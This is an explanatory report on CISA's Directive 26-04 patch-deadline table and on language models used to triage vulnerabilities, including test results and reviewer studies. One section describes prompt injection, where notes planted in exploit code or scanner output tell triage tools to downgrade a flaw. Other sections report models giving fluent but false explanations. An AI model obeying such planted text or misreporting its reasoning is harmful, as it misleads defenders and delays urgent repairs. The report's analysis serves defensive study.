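Directive 22-01 created the KEV catalogue in November 2021 and ordered agencies to fix everything in it by set dates. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the periods as 14 days for recent CVEs and six months for older ones, but CISA also set other periods. NIST's *CVE-2025-54236*, the database entry for a flaw in Adobe's online-shop software, shows that the flaw was listed on 24 October 2025 with a deadline of 14 November, three weeks later. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

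Directive 26-04 bases the deadline on the machine as well as the flaw. Under 22-01, a listed flaw had the same deadline on a public web server as on a laptop that never left the building.

### Four questions and 16 combinations

The directive has four questions, each with two possible answers:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
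- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding vulnerable machines to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

Attacks that reliably reveal login credentials count as total control. Those that give the attacker limited control, leak some information, or only shut the software down count as partial control.

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

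| In KEV? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if machine not exposed | Deadline if machine publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
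| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |

"Next upgrade" means staff should fix the flaw at the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Forensic triage is a quick investigation of whether attackers have already broken into the machine.

Every combination with three or four dangerous answers has a three-day deadline. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, gave reporters this rule of thumb, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. A KEV flaw that gives total control has a 14-day deadline if the machine is not exposed and the attack can't be automated, so Tenable is too broad in saying that the three-day deadline applies to every such flaw.

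For combinations with fewer dangerous answers, counting is not enough, and in fact no points system could reproduce the table. Suppose each dangerous answer earned some points ($k$ for KEV listing, $e$ for exposure, $a$ for automation, $t$ for total control) and a higher total meant a shorter deadline. On a machine that is not exposed, a KEV listing alone leads to 14 days, while automation and total control together lead to 60. Therefore

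$$k > a+t .$$

On an exposed machine, automation and total control lead to three days, while a KEV listing without either leads to 14. Therefore

$$e+a+t > e+k, \quad\text{so}\quad a+t > k .$$

Whether an attack can be automated matters more for machines that face the internet, because an automated attack can find and take over any vulnerable one. On an internal machine, evidence that somebody has already used the flaw matters more. A decision table can rank the two factors differently in each case, which is an advantage over the weighted sum of scores that Hellsten and colleagues suggested, where each factor has a fixed weight.

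### When the clock starts

The deadlines run in calendar days, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency finds the flaw on a machine and records it in the federal reporting system, whichever happens first. An agency that never scans a machine therefore has no deadline for fixing flaws on it that are not in the catalogue.

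Read literally, the wording can set a deadline that has already passed. Suppose an agency records an unlisted flaw on 1 March with a 60-day deadline, and CISA lists it on 20 March, which shortens the period to three days. The three days would still run from 1 March, so they would have ended before the listing. Presumably the due date that CISA sets when it lists a flaw applies instead.

A change in the facts can also extend the deadline. If staff disconnect an exposed machine from the internet, the answer to the first question changes from yes to no, and they usually get more time to install the patch.

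### Two flaws worked through the table

In October 2026 the makers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, fixed two flaws together known as php2shell. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported on 21 October that the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without a password and affected every PHP installation that served web pages. CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit them. Suppose the table is already binding and an agency runs a small public website about visitor parking on PHP. The server is exposed, the flaws are not in the KEV catalogue, the attack is presumably automatable (it needs no password), and the attacker gains total control, so the agency has three days to patch.

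CISA listed the flaws on 26 October. The deadline for the parking website would still be three days, but staff would also have to carry out forensic triage. For a PHP server that only staff can reach, the listing would cut the deadline from 60 days to three and require the same triage.

The second flaw is hypothetical. An agency keeps the disability claims of two million people in a database that is reachable only from its own network, and a flaw in the database software lets anyone with a staff login take full control. The machine is not exposed, the flaw is not in the catalogue, and the attack is hard to automate because it requires a stolen login. Given those three answers, the fact that an attacker would gain total control does not change the deadline. The agency can wait until the next major upgrade to fix the flaw, which may be years away. If CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the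 agency has 14 days.

### Whether importance to the public can change a deadline

The parking website comes before the claims database because none of the four questions concerns what a system is for. Technical impact measures how much control over the software an attacker gains, so a flaw that lets an attacker shut down a payments system without controlling it counts as partial, even if a million people would miss a payment. Agencies must also label each machine that outsiders can reach with its owner, its type, whether it is exposed, and whether it is in live use or for development. The required labels do not include how many people depend on the machine, and the table treats live and development machines alike.

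CISA puts the edge of the network first because, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, it has observed that attackers inside a network typically spread by misusing legitimate tools already there and seldom need a software flaw. Agencies are supposed to counter this by other means, such as dividing the network into sealed-off parts and using logins that resist phishing. If that is right, patching the parking website may protect the claims database better than patching the database itself. But the argument works only where an agency has those other protections, and the table has no question about them. An agency whose whole network is open to anyone with one stolen password gets the same deadline for its claims database as one with a well-divided network.

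Leaving out a system's importance also makes the deadlines easier to audit. If importance counted, each agency would have to rate its own systems, and an agency short of staff would have a motive to rate them unimportant.

The deadlines are maximums, since the directive requires repair "as quickly as possible". An agency can decide to fix the claims database this month, and if it doesn't, its managers can be asked why. Agencies have less freedom to take longer than the deadline allows. CISA tells agencies in its guidance to contact it about "special use cases" in which a patch would cause severe difficulty, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). A system's importance can justify an earlier repair, or perhaps a later one with CISA's help, but it does not change the deadline in the table.

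### Who supplies the answers

CISA answers three of the four questions. It decides what enters the KEV catalogue, and its Vulnrichment programme adds the answers on automation and control to the public CVE records. According to the directive's text, as Red Sky Alliance reproduces it, CISA will provide these answers for every CVE. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had them on the day CISA issued the directive. VulnCheck sells the missing answers, so it has a commercial interest in the gap. Many of the CVEs without answers may also be old, since Vulnrichment launched only in 2024.

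A missing answer matters most for an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine, because the deadline could be three, 14 or 60 days depending on the answers about automation and control. The agency's staff then have to make the judgement themselves or buy it from a supplier. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that the information may be incomplete or hard to verify.

The agency itself must answer the question about exposure. A wrong "no" lengthens the deadline in six of the table's eight rows, in one case from three days to 60. The mistake may be accidental, for example if a contractor connected a test server to the internet years ago and told nobody.

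CISA therefore wants a check on the agency's answer. It scans federal networks from outside through its Cyber Hygiene service, but IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out that many agencies had blocked the addresses from which it scans. The directive ordered them to remove the blocks at once. Agencies must also confirm their public internet addresses and domain names every quarter. If CISA's scan and the agency's own records disagree about a machine, it counts as exposed if either shows that it is. This rule is sensible because the agency benefits from saying that a machine is not exposed.

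The agency's managers still decide whether to patch, disconnect or replace a machine, when to schedule the upgrades that deferred repairs are waiting for, and which flaws to fix first when several have the same deadline. Because the table has only five possible outcomes, it produces far larger ties than CVSS does, and an agency could use EPSS scores to break them.

### What happens to 200,000 findings

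CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, CISA found that 1% of vulnerabilities were due for repair in three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At an agency with 200,000 vulnerabilities, the same percentages would mean 2,000 due in three days and 120,000 left for the next upgrade. The remaining 78,000 would be due in 14 or 60 days.

These figures come from one agency, although some accounts of the briefing, including AFCEA's, present them as figures for federal agencies in general. An agency with more public websites would probably have a larger share of urgent findings. A single automated update might clear half of the 2,000 urgent findings overnight, but forensic triage can't be done in bulk, because somebody has to check each affected machine for signs of an intruder. The 78,000 findings in the middle may be more work. Even if all of them had a 60-day deadline, staff would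 have to clear an average of 1,300 a day.

The 120,000 deferred findings have no deadline. If one in 20,000 led to a break-in before the upgrade (an invented rate), the agency would suffer six break-ins. A risk acceptance would have a signature and an expiry date, but the table lets the agency wait without either until an upgrade that it schedules and can postpone. CISA is answerable for the rule and the agency for the upgrade date, so each could blame the other after a break-in.

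An agency also gets a new deadline for a deferred flaw if CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue or somebody connects the machine to the internet. Staff cannot check 120,000 findings by hand every day, so they need software to match the findings against the catalogue and the exposure records. If that software failed, urgent flaws would stay marked "next upgrade" without anyone having decided to leave them there.

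The directive requires CISA to reassess the deadlines against data once per fiscal year and to report on agencies' progress to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget director and the National Cyber Director. Neither requirement obliges CISA to publish the results, so the people whose claims are in the database may never see them.

### Can agencies meet a three-day deadline?

Tod Beardsley used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero. According to CyberScoop, he expects frequent three-day deadlines and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can currently meet them.

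His first point is compatible with CISA's 1%, which is a share of findings, not a count of deadlines. The KEV catalogue grew to 1,526 entries between November 2021 and February 2026, an average of about 30 a month. If one in five new entries gave an agency a three-day deadline, the agency would face about six of these a month.

According to AFCEA, Butera replied that agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline, and that this was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours. That choice shows some restraint but is not evidence that three days is feasible. The small number of urgent findings, the 180 days of preparation and CISA's offer to help with triage are better arguments. CISA had also discussed the new periods with a few agencies beforehand.

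Evidence from elsewhere supports Beardsley. In Verizon's data, 60% to 70% of KEV-listed instances were still open after seven days. At that pace, an agency with 2,000 urgent findings would have 1,200 to 1,400 of them open four days after the deadline. The organisations in Verizon's data had no three-day order to obey, so agencies may do better, but they would need to be much faster to meet the deadline. Cybersecurity Dive notes that many agencies, including some large departments, have small security teams and an incomplete picture of their own machines, and AFCEA mentions severe recent cuts to their budgets and staff.

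Butera also hoped that the directive would "not require additional work", because agencies could postpone the less urgent repairs. This looks optimistic, since every KEV flaw still has a deadline of 14 days or less, so nothing in the catalogue can wait for an upgrade. Neither of the old directives covered unlisted flaws on internal machines, and some of these now have a 60-day limit. Postponing repairs saves work only where an agency had been patching such flaws faster than CISA required, or where 19-02 had set a shorter deadline for an exposed machine.

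The deadline may also arrive before a patch exists. Cybersecurity Dive warns that software makers sometimes need more than three days to write one, and that an agency might then have to run without a critical system until the patch arrives. Wiley Rein's lawyers call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and say that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch. They also warn that people may misread the guidance as a patching schedule for every organisation, though CISA encourages other organisations to adopt the approach.

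### Forensic triage, hour by hour

Three of the 16 combinations require forensic triage. In all three the flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives total control, and the machine is exposed or the attack is automatable, or both. Patching such a machine does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the schedule in CISA's guidance, which counts from the moment of the KEV listing:

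| Hours after listing | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team and set up communications that do not rely on the affected network |
| 2–24 | Save evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, such as the contents of its memory, then install the patch |
| 6–24 | Begin to isolate the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker |
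| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline, the findings and recommended next steps |

The order in the second row matters because patching often requires a restart, which erases the machine's memory. A team that patches first could meet the deadline but destroy the best evidence of a break-in. The schedule also depends on someone being on duty. CISA listed the PHP flaws on a Monday evening, so the first step would have been due that night.

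The final report is useful for accountability because it records what staff knew and did in the three days after the listing. Butera acknowledged that triage will be a new step for some agencies.

### Cloud suppliers

Much federal data is stored on cloud companies' machines. The directive binds contractors directly only if their contracts require it, but agencies must review those contracts and remain responsible for ensuring the systems comply. For most large suppliers, the pressure to comply comes through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

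On 16 June FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new vulnerability rules would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, the same day as the directive's deadlines. It had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period to January 2028. The grace period now ends on 7 March 2027. Until then, a supplier that does not follow the rules can keep its certificate under a corrective plan, with notice to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certificate. FedRAMP also judged that monthly scans, which most of its older certified services rely on, are insufficient.

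Its rules differ from the directive's in two ways. Suppliers must assume that an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it is not, so a gap in CISA's data leads to a shorter deadline. But they may also leave a KEV flaw unrepaired past its deadline for "valid technical reasons", and they can respond to other flaws by blocking the route of attack instead of installing a patch. A supplier that ignores the rules risks losing its federal customers, whereas the directive sets no comparable penalty for an agency.

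### The PHP flaws and the first evidence on compliance

CISA gave agencies 60 days, until 9 August 2026, to change their procedures (FedRAMP's notice gives 7 August). The deadlines in the table became binding after 180 days, on 7 December. Agencies had to follow the due dates in the KEV catalogue throughout.

*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the PHP flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Directive 19-02 would have given agencies 15 days to fix them on public websites, but CISA had revoked it in June and the new table was not yet binding. From 21 October, agencies therefore seem to have had only CISA's urgent advice. The KEV listing on Monday 26 October then set a deadline of Thursday, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). The new table would also require a fix within three days, whether or not the server was public.

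The listing shows how much can depend on CISA's answer to the seemingly factual question of whether a flaw has been exploited. Security companies had recorded thousands of failed attacks. Two of them, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had also announced successful attacks but then withdrawn the claim. CISA would not describe what it had seen, but a spokesperson pointed to the catalogue's rules, which count an attempt as exploitation even if it fails. The decision is easy to defend, because several experts had found working ways to exploit the flaws by that Sunday. But unless CISA had shared more evidence in private, an official who had to justify taking a public service offline that week could cite only the listing.

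Nobody can yet measure how well agencies comply with the full table, because it binds them only from 7 December. Greig found it unclear how many federal systems use PHP. The nearest figure is for the whole internet and comes from Censys, a company that scans it. Censys counted 42 million public PHP services, of which more than 10 million, about a quarter, had been patched in the six days since 21 October. The table would give agencies half that time. Many of the unpatched services run versions so old that their owners probably cannot update them, and a federal agency with such a server would have to disconnect or replace it.

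## Language models that triage weaknesses, and the people who check them

CVE records often lack information needed to use CISA's decision table, so staff have to look for it in vulnerability descriptions, manufacturers' notices and exploit code. Much of this material is ordinary prose, which large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can process quickly. Researchers and suppliers therefore use them for triage, the first sorting that decides which findings get attention. Staff can also tell a model what their organisation does, which CVSS base scores and EPSS scores do not reflect.

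### From scanner output to recommendation

Triage systems often combine a language model with conventional software. Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVM*, describe one that works in six steps:

1. It converts the scanner's output into uniform records. Fixed rules handle the standard formats, and a language model reads logs that follow no standard.
2. It checks each finding against the software actually in use and drops those that do not apply.
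3. If a CVE has no CVSS answers yet, a small language model trained for the purpose predicts them from the description. The system can flag its least confident predictions for a person.
4. It merges the results into one record per finding and checks that no field is missing.
5. It drops findings with a CVSS score below 7 and sorts the rest into the standard severity bands.
6. A language model writes advice on the repair, using documents it retrieves from sources such as the National Vulnerability Database. A person must approve any change that could destroy something or disrupt a live service.

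Here the language model writes the advice, but a fixed rule in step 5 sets the order. In one test the system cut 3,983 findings to 82. A team could work through 82, but the reduction does not show whether any of the 3,901 discarded findings was dangerous. In the earlier invented example, the social-care case system scored 6.5, so a cutoff of 7 would have discarded it.

Other systems leave the judgement to the model. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, gave each model the public record of one vulnerability, a short description of the organisation, and the four questions in CISA's original SSVC guide. Three of the questions cover exploitation, automation and control, as in the directive, and the fourth covers how badly an attack would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. The model picks from fixed answers, such as "none", "public proof of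 concept" or "active" for exploitation, and can also answer "unknown". An ordinary program then looks up the combination of answers in the decision tree to get one of four outcomes: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend or Act.

The model therefore never compares one flaw with another. It answers questions about each flaw separately, and the tree does the ranking.

### A test of four models

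Al Haddad and colleagues tested four inexpensive models (ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1) on 384 real vulnerabilities that CISA had already assessed. They worded the request in twelve ways. Some prompts simply asked the question, some included worked examples, and others told the model to criticise and revise its own answer or to adopt a role. Each query also told the model to answer as if it worked for one of three organisations, which were a country's only electricity generator, a supermarket chain and a small-town leisure centre. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries.

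They scored the answers to each question with F1, which combines efficiency and coverage. Under their statistical names, precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is an average that stays low if either ratio is low. A rule with 50% coverage and 14% efficiency has an ordinary average of 0.32 but an F1 of only 0.22. The best scores were:

| Question | Best F1 | Model and wording |
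|---|---|---|
| Are attackers using the flaw? | 0.79 | Gemini, with worked reasoning steps |
| Can they automate the attack? | 0.66 | Gemini, with worked reasoning steps |
| How much control would they gain? | 0.65 | Gemini, revising its own answer |
| How much harm to mission and wellbeing? | 0.43 | Gemini, given a situation to imagine |

An F1 score combines recall, the share of exploited flaws that a model finds, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. An F1 of 0.79 therefore does not mean that 79% of the answers were right. A model with 79% recall and 79% precision scores 0.79, but so does one with 95% recall and 68% precision, which misses only about a quarter as many exploited flaws. A buyer who cares more about missed attacks than wasted repairs should ask for precision and recall separately.

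CISA's published data often leave the middle two questions unanswered. A score of about 0.65 is a weak basis for filling that gap, since a wrong answer on automation can change a federal deadline from three days to 14. ChatGPT's score on exploitation also ranged from 0.13 to 0.63 depending on which of the twelve versions of the request it received, and versions with worked examples generally did best.

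Al Haddad and colleagues then ran the models' answers through the decision tree and compared the outcomes with those from CISA's answers. For the question about mission and wellbeing, which CISA does not answer, they assigned a value to each imaginary organisation. The table gives shares of the 41,472 outcomes per model, rounded:

| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Unknown or error |
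|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 54% | 19% | 12% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 28% | 43% | 5% | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 29% | 2% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19% | 64% | 2% | 15% |

Every model overstated urgency more often than it understated it. Gemini was the most accurate, but it understated urgency more often than the other three models combined. A hospital that chose Gemini for its accuracy would have had more of the errors that leave dangerous flaws unfixed.

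Raw agreement can flatter a model, because most flaws belong in "Track" and a model that often says "Track" will often be right by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two sets of ratings agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 flaws belong in Track and 20 in Act, and a model also assigns 80 to Track and 20 to Act. By chance alone, it would match the official answers on $0.8^2+0.2^2$, or 68%, of the flaws. If it matches them on 71%, its kappa is $0.03/0.32$, or about 0.09. For the electricity company, the four models' kappas were between 0.06 and 0.10, barely better than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as Attend instead of Act. Only DeepSeek reached the level conventionally called "fair" on this measure, because its mistakes were usually only one category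 off.

The answer key rates every flaw at the electricity company as a serious threat to mission and wellbeing, including one in software that only prints the canteen menu. A model that reasonably answered "low" for the menu software would have lost marks, so 0.43 may understate how well the models could answer that question.

EPSS is the obvious baseline for such a tool. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*, by Empirical Security, compares language models with EPSS for an organisation that can repair 10% of all CVEs. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 covered about 20% of exploited flaws, Gemini 2.5 about 35%, and EPSS 80%. Random selection would cover 10%. Empirical Security has an interest in the result, because it runs EPSS and sells a model that it says reaches 95%. EPSS probably also benefits from being tested on the kind of evidence it learned from. Still, the gap is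 large, and the language models also gave only a few distinct scores, which creates the same problem of ties that CVSS has.

### What newer models have changed

All of these models are now old. More importantly, models can now both read about a flaw and test it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published evidence on agents, which are models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own. Agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help even before the most powerful models of 2026 appeared. Models that anyone can download later matched them at finding and confirming flaws.

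Confirming that a flaw can be exploited does not establish how urgent it is to fix. In *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), agents attacked small applications built around 603 known flaws and succeeded on about 68% of them, whether the EPSS and CVSS scores were high or low.

Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search open-source software for unknown flaws and rate their severity. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), human reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094 (62.4% of the findings checked). The model therefore overrated 493 flaws, or 31% of those confirmed as real. The sample included only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so it can't show how many flaws the model rated too low.

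Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2% as real. The security company VulnCheck had earlier questioned this kind of figure, pointing out that Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than repaired ones, and that only one of the model's five reported findings in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, turned out to be a vulnerability. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, and these may not be worth a public body's time.

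These figures also do not cover a council's task of ranking known flaws on its own machines. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, most of them on that kind of task or a similar one. The models did best at predicting severity scores and worse at predicting exploitation or producing a ranking. Adding context improved rankings compared with sorting by CVSS alone, but the models' advantage over older methods varied from one period to another. Only seven of the studies had published their code, data or prompts.

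In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (2026), Al Haddad and colleagues found that models did better on vulnerabilities published after their training data ended than on earlier ones. The opposite might be expected, since a model may have read the answers to older test questions during training. Ullah and colleagues think this points to differences between older and newer records. Memorisation therefore does not fully explain good scores, but a supplier's results on last year's vulnerabilities are still a poor guide to how well its model will handle next year's.

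### Why ratings drift upwards

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) studied why models overstate severity. They gave eight models the full text of 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders to report flaws. For each report, the software's maker and the reporter had agreed on the CVSS answers. At best, a model chose the correct severity band for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included one worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

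Feng and colleagues traced the errors to three habits, using a close reading of four reports and an example from the CVSS specification:

- **The models treated possible harm as actual harm.** One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned what an attacker might do next. The flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating scored the loss of confidentiality as high.
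- **They confused how bad the damage is with how far it reaches.** CVSS asks whether an attack crosses from one security authority into another. Models said yes because the damage was serious, even for an example that the specification itself answers with no.
- **They assumed the worst when information was missing.** CVSS asks assessors to score only what the evidence supports.

One plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify rating a flaw as high, and few reports give enough information to rule out such a route confidently, as a low rating requires. Even a very capable model is therefore likely to rate some flaws too high.

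The eight models were mostly old, but Feng and colleagues also gave four reports to Claude Opus 5.5, with a calculator and the CVSS specification. It made no arithmetic mistakes. One report described a website that let users change their email address without a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rearranged the report to separate claims from observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. People disagreed even more about this flaw, scoring it 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the National Vulnerability Database. This single case shows that a much stronger model can still make the mistake, but not how often.

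Errors also accumulate within a CVSS score, because a base score depends on the answers to eight questions. Feng and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5 answered about 79% of individual CVSS questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws ($0.79^8$). The true share is probably higher, since a confusing description is likely to cause several mistakes at once.

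Overstating urgency can do harm when a team can make only a fixed number of repairs, because less urgent findings displace urgent ones. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 5,000 findings are truly urgent and staff can repair 500. If a tool marks 2,500 as urgent, including all 500 that are, and staff have no way to rank them further, they will repair about 100 of the truly urgent ones.

### What the model does not know about the organisation

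Telling a model that the user works for a council does not give it details such as which server holds the child-protection register or whether a firewall already blocks the attack. Sometimes nobody has written these details down. Ullah and colleagues note that rating a flaw in general differs from rating it on a particular machine, and that developers train most models on general ratings.

Staff can give the model more detail, but a list of unpatched machines with notes on what each one holds would also help an attacker. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the council has to send the supplier that list. Running a model in-house avoids this, but it needs computing power that many teams lack, and the small models they could run may be much worse. When given no worked example, one such model, Mistral-7B, answered a different question from the one asked for 116 of the 240 reports in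 Feng and colleagues' test.

### Answers that vary and reasons that mislead

A generative model's output is partly random, so the same input can produce different outputs, as GAO points out in its November assessment. If a model rates a certain kind of flaw "Act" 80% of the time and "Attend" otherwise, two runs will disagree on $2\times0.8\times0.2$, or 32%, of such flaws. Al Haddad and colleagues ran everything three times for this reason, but a council that runs its tool once will not see the variation. Ullah and colleagues describe a study in which severity judgements also changed with the other vulnerabilities in the same batch. An official asked a year later why a repair was delayed may be unable to reproduce the recommendation unless someone saved the output, the prompt and the model's version.

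Models also write reasons for their answers, and these can be fluent but false. In Feng and colleagues' study, two models gave a score of 9.8 for a set of CVSS answers whose correct score was 10.0. DeepSeek R1's explanation cited a value supposedly recalled from the official calculator, and LLaMA-3.1-405B's used a numerical weight that CVSS does not contain. A reader without a calculator would have had little reason to doubt either explanation. This mistake is easy to prevent by calculating the score with ordinary software. A false claim that a flaw "requires physical access" is harder to catch, because a reviewer has to check the original record.

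### Text planted in the records

A language model receives its instructions and the record it is assessing as one stream of text, so a sentence in the record can work as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. An attacker could publish exploit code with a note saying that experts have found the flaw harmless and that automated tools should classify it as "Track". An intruder who controls a scanned machine could also insert instructions into the text it sends, which can appear in the scanner's output. Attackers could also use prompt injection to make trivial flaws look urgent and waste a team's time.

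It is unclear how well this would work against a triage tool. Al Haddad and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with their records, but warned that false entries in public databases could mislead both models and people. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. Exaggeration is a milder kind of manipulation that needs no hidden instructions. Platforms such as Huntr typically pay more for severe flaws, so reporters have a reason to describe the worst conceivable outcome, and the models in Feng and colleagues' study tended to take such descriptions at face value.

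Planted text can do less damage if software reads KEV listings directly from the catalogue and takes exposure from network records, because the text can then affect only the answers left to the model. But for an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine, changing the model's answers from "automatable, total control" to "not automatable, partial control" would still extend the federal deadline from three days to 60.

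### How to test a tool before relying on it

GAO based its assessment on documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. It found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in cyber defence or attack, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. A council comparing two suppliers therefore has no standard test to ask for. GAO also found that the tools are difficult to test and that defenders lack data and guidance on how to use them.

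One of GAO's policy options is to validate a tool's output before and during use. A council could do a basic version by running the tool on last year's findings and checking how high it ranks the flaws that attackers later exploited. Another option is to keep a rule-based fallback in case the AI fails or behaves unexpectedly. EPSS scores or CISA's decision table could serve as this fallback. GAO also lists measures to sustain workers' existing security skills. Staff who no longer rank findings themselves may gradually lose the ability to tell when a ranking is wrong, which would leave nobody to run the fallback.

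### Do reviewers catch wrong advice?

Arifin et al. and Ullah et al. both rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people do this unreliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

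These participants were not security analysts, and expertise seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three studies of experts doing familiar work did find some bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. These studies used different tasks, so expertise may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the results are a reason to expect an experienced analyst to do better than the online workers did.

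Evidence from security teams is thinner and harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built with analysts over more than a year in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts. During the last four months, analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. They also grew more comfortable trusting it as they shaped its behaviour. This could mean that the assistant was good, that analysts had stopped checking it carefully, or both. Finding out would require data on how often they reused output that was wrong. *ContextBuddy* (2025) presents a tool that suggests which information to look at when investigating an alert. The planned user study would measure accuracy as well as speed, trust and mental effort, but it was designed for non-experts, and testing with real analysts was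 left to future work.

The reviews of Anthropic's findings are better evidence that checking can work. The reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings as not real and downgraded 493 more, so they changed the model's assessment in 38% of cases. They reproduced each flaw before judging it, rather than only reading the model's explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewers may also have made mistakes. Such careful review took time, and by November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 (17%) of the 37,966 candidate flaws produced by the model and related models. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

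It is less clear whether written explanations help reviewers. An explanation can point an analyst to the fact that matters, or it can make a wrong answer more convincing. Ullah and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, none of which measured whether a model's explanations changed analysts' decisions, and they recommend an experiment to find out.

Time pressure probably makes review worse, since the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that reviewers skip corrections that take effort. If an agency had 2,000 findings due in three days and assigned one analyst to check them all, the analyst would have 43 seconds for each, working eight hours a day. Grouping findings by CVE would help, but nobody can reproduce an attack in 43 seconds. The analyst's signature approving the list would then be little evidence that anybody had checked it.

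### When a person and a model do better together

Adding a reviewer can make decisions worse as well as better, because reviewers sometimes overrule good advice. Let $a$ be the share of a model's recommendations that are right, $c$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and $d$ the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. The share of correct final decisions is

$$a(1-d)+(1-a)c,$$

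which is higher than the model's own share only if $(1-a)c>ad$.

A reviewer might correct half of a model's wrong recommendations and wrongly change 5% of the right ones (invented figures). With a model that is right 54% of the time, like Gemini in Al Haddad and colleagues' test, the two together would be right about 74% of the time. That is much better than the model alone, but if the reviewer would have been right 80% of the time without the tool, using it has made the decisions worse. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the two together would be right 90.5% of the time, which is well above the reviewer's 80% but only slightly better than the model alone. If the reviewer wrongly changed 6% of the right recommendations instead of 5%, the result would be slightly worse than the model alone.

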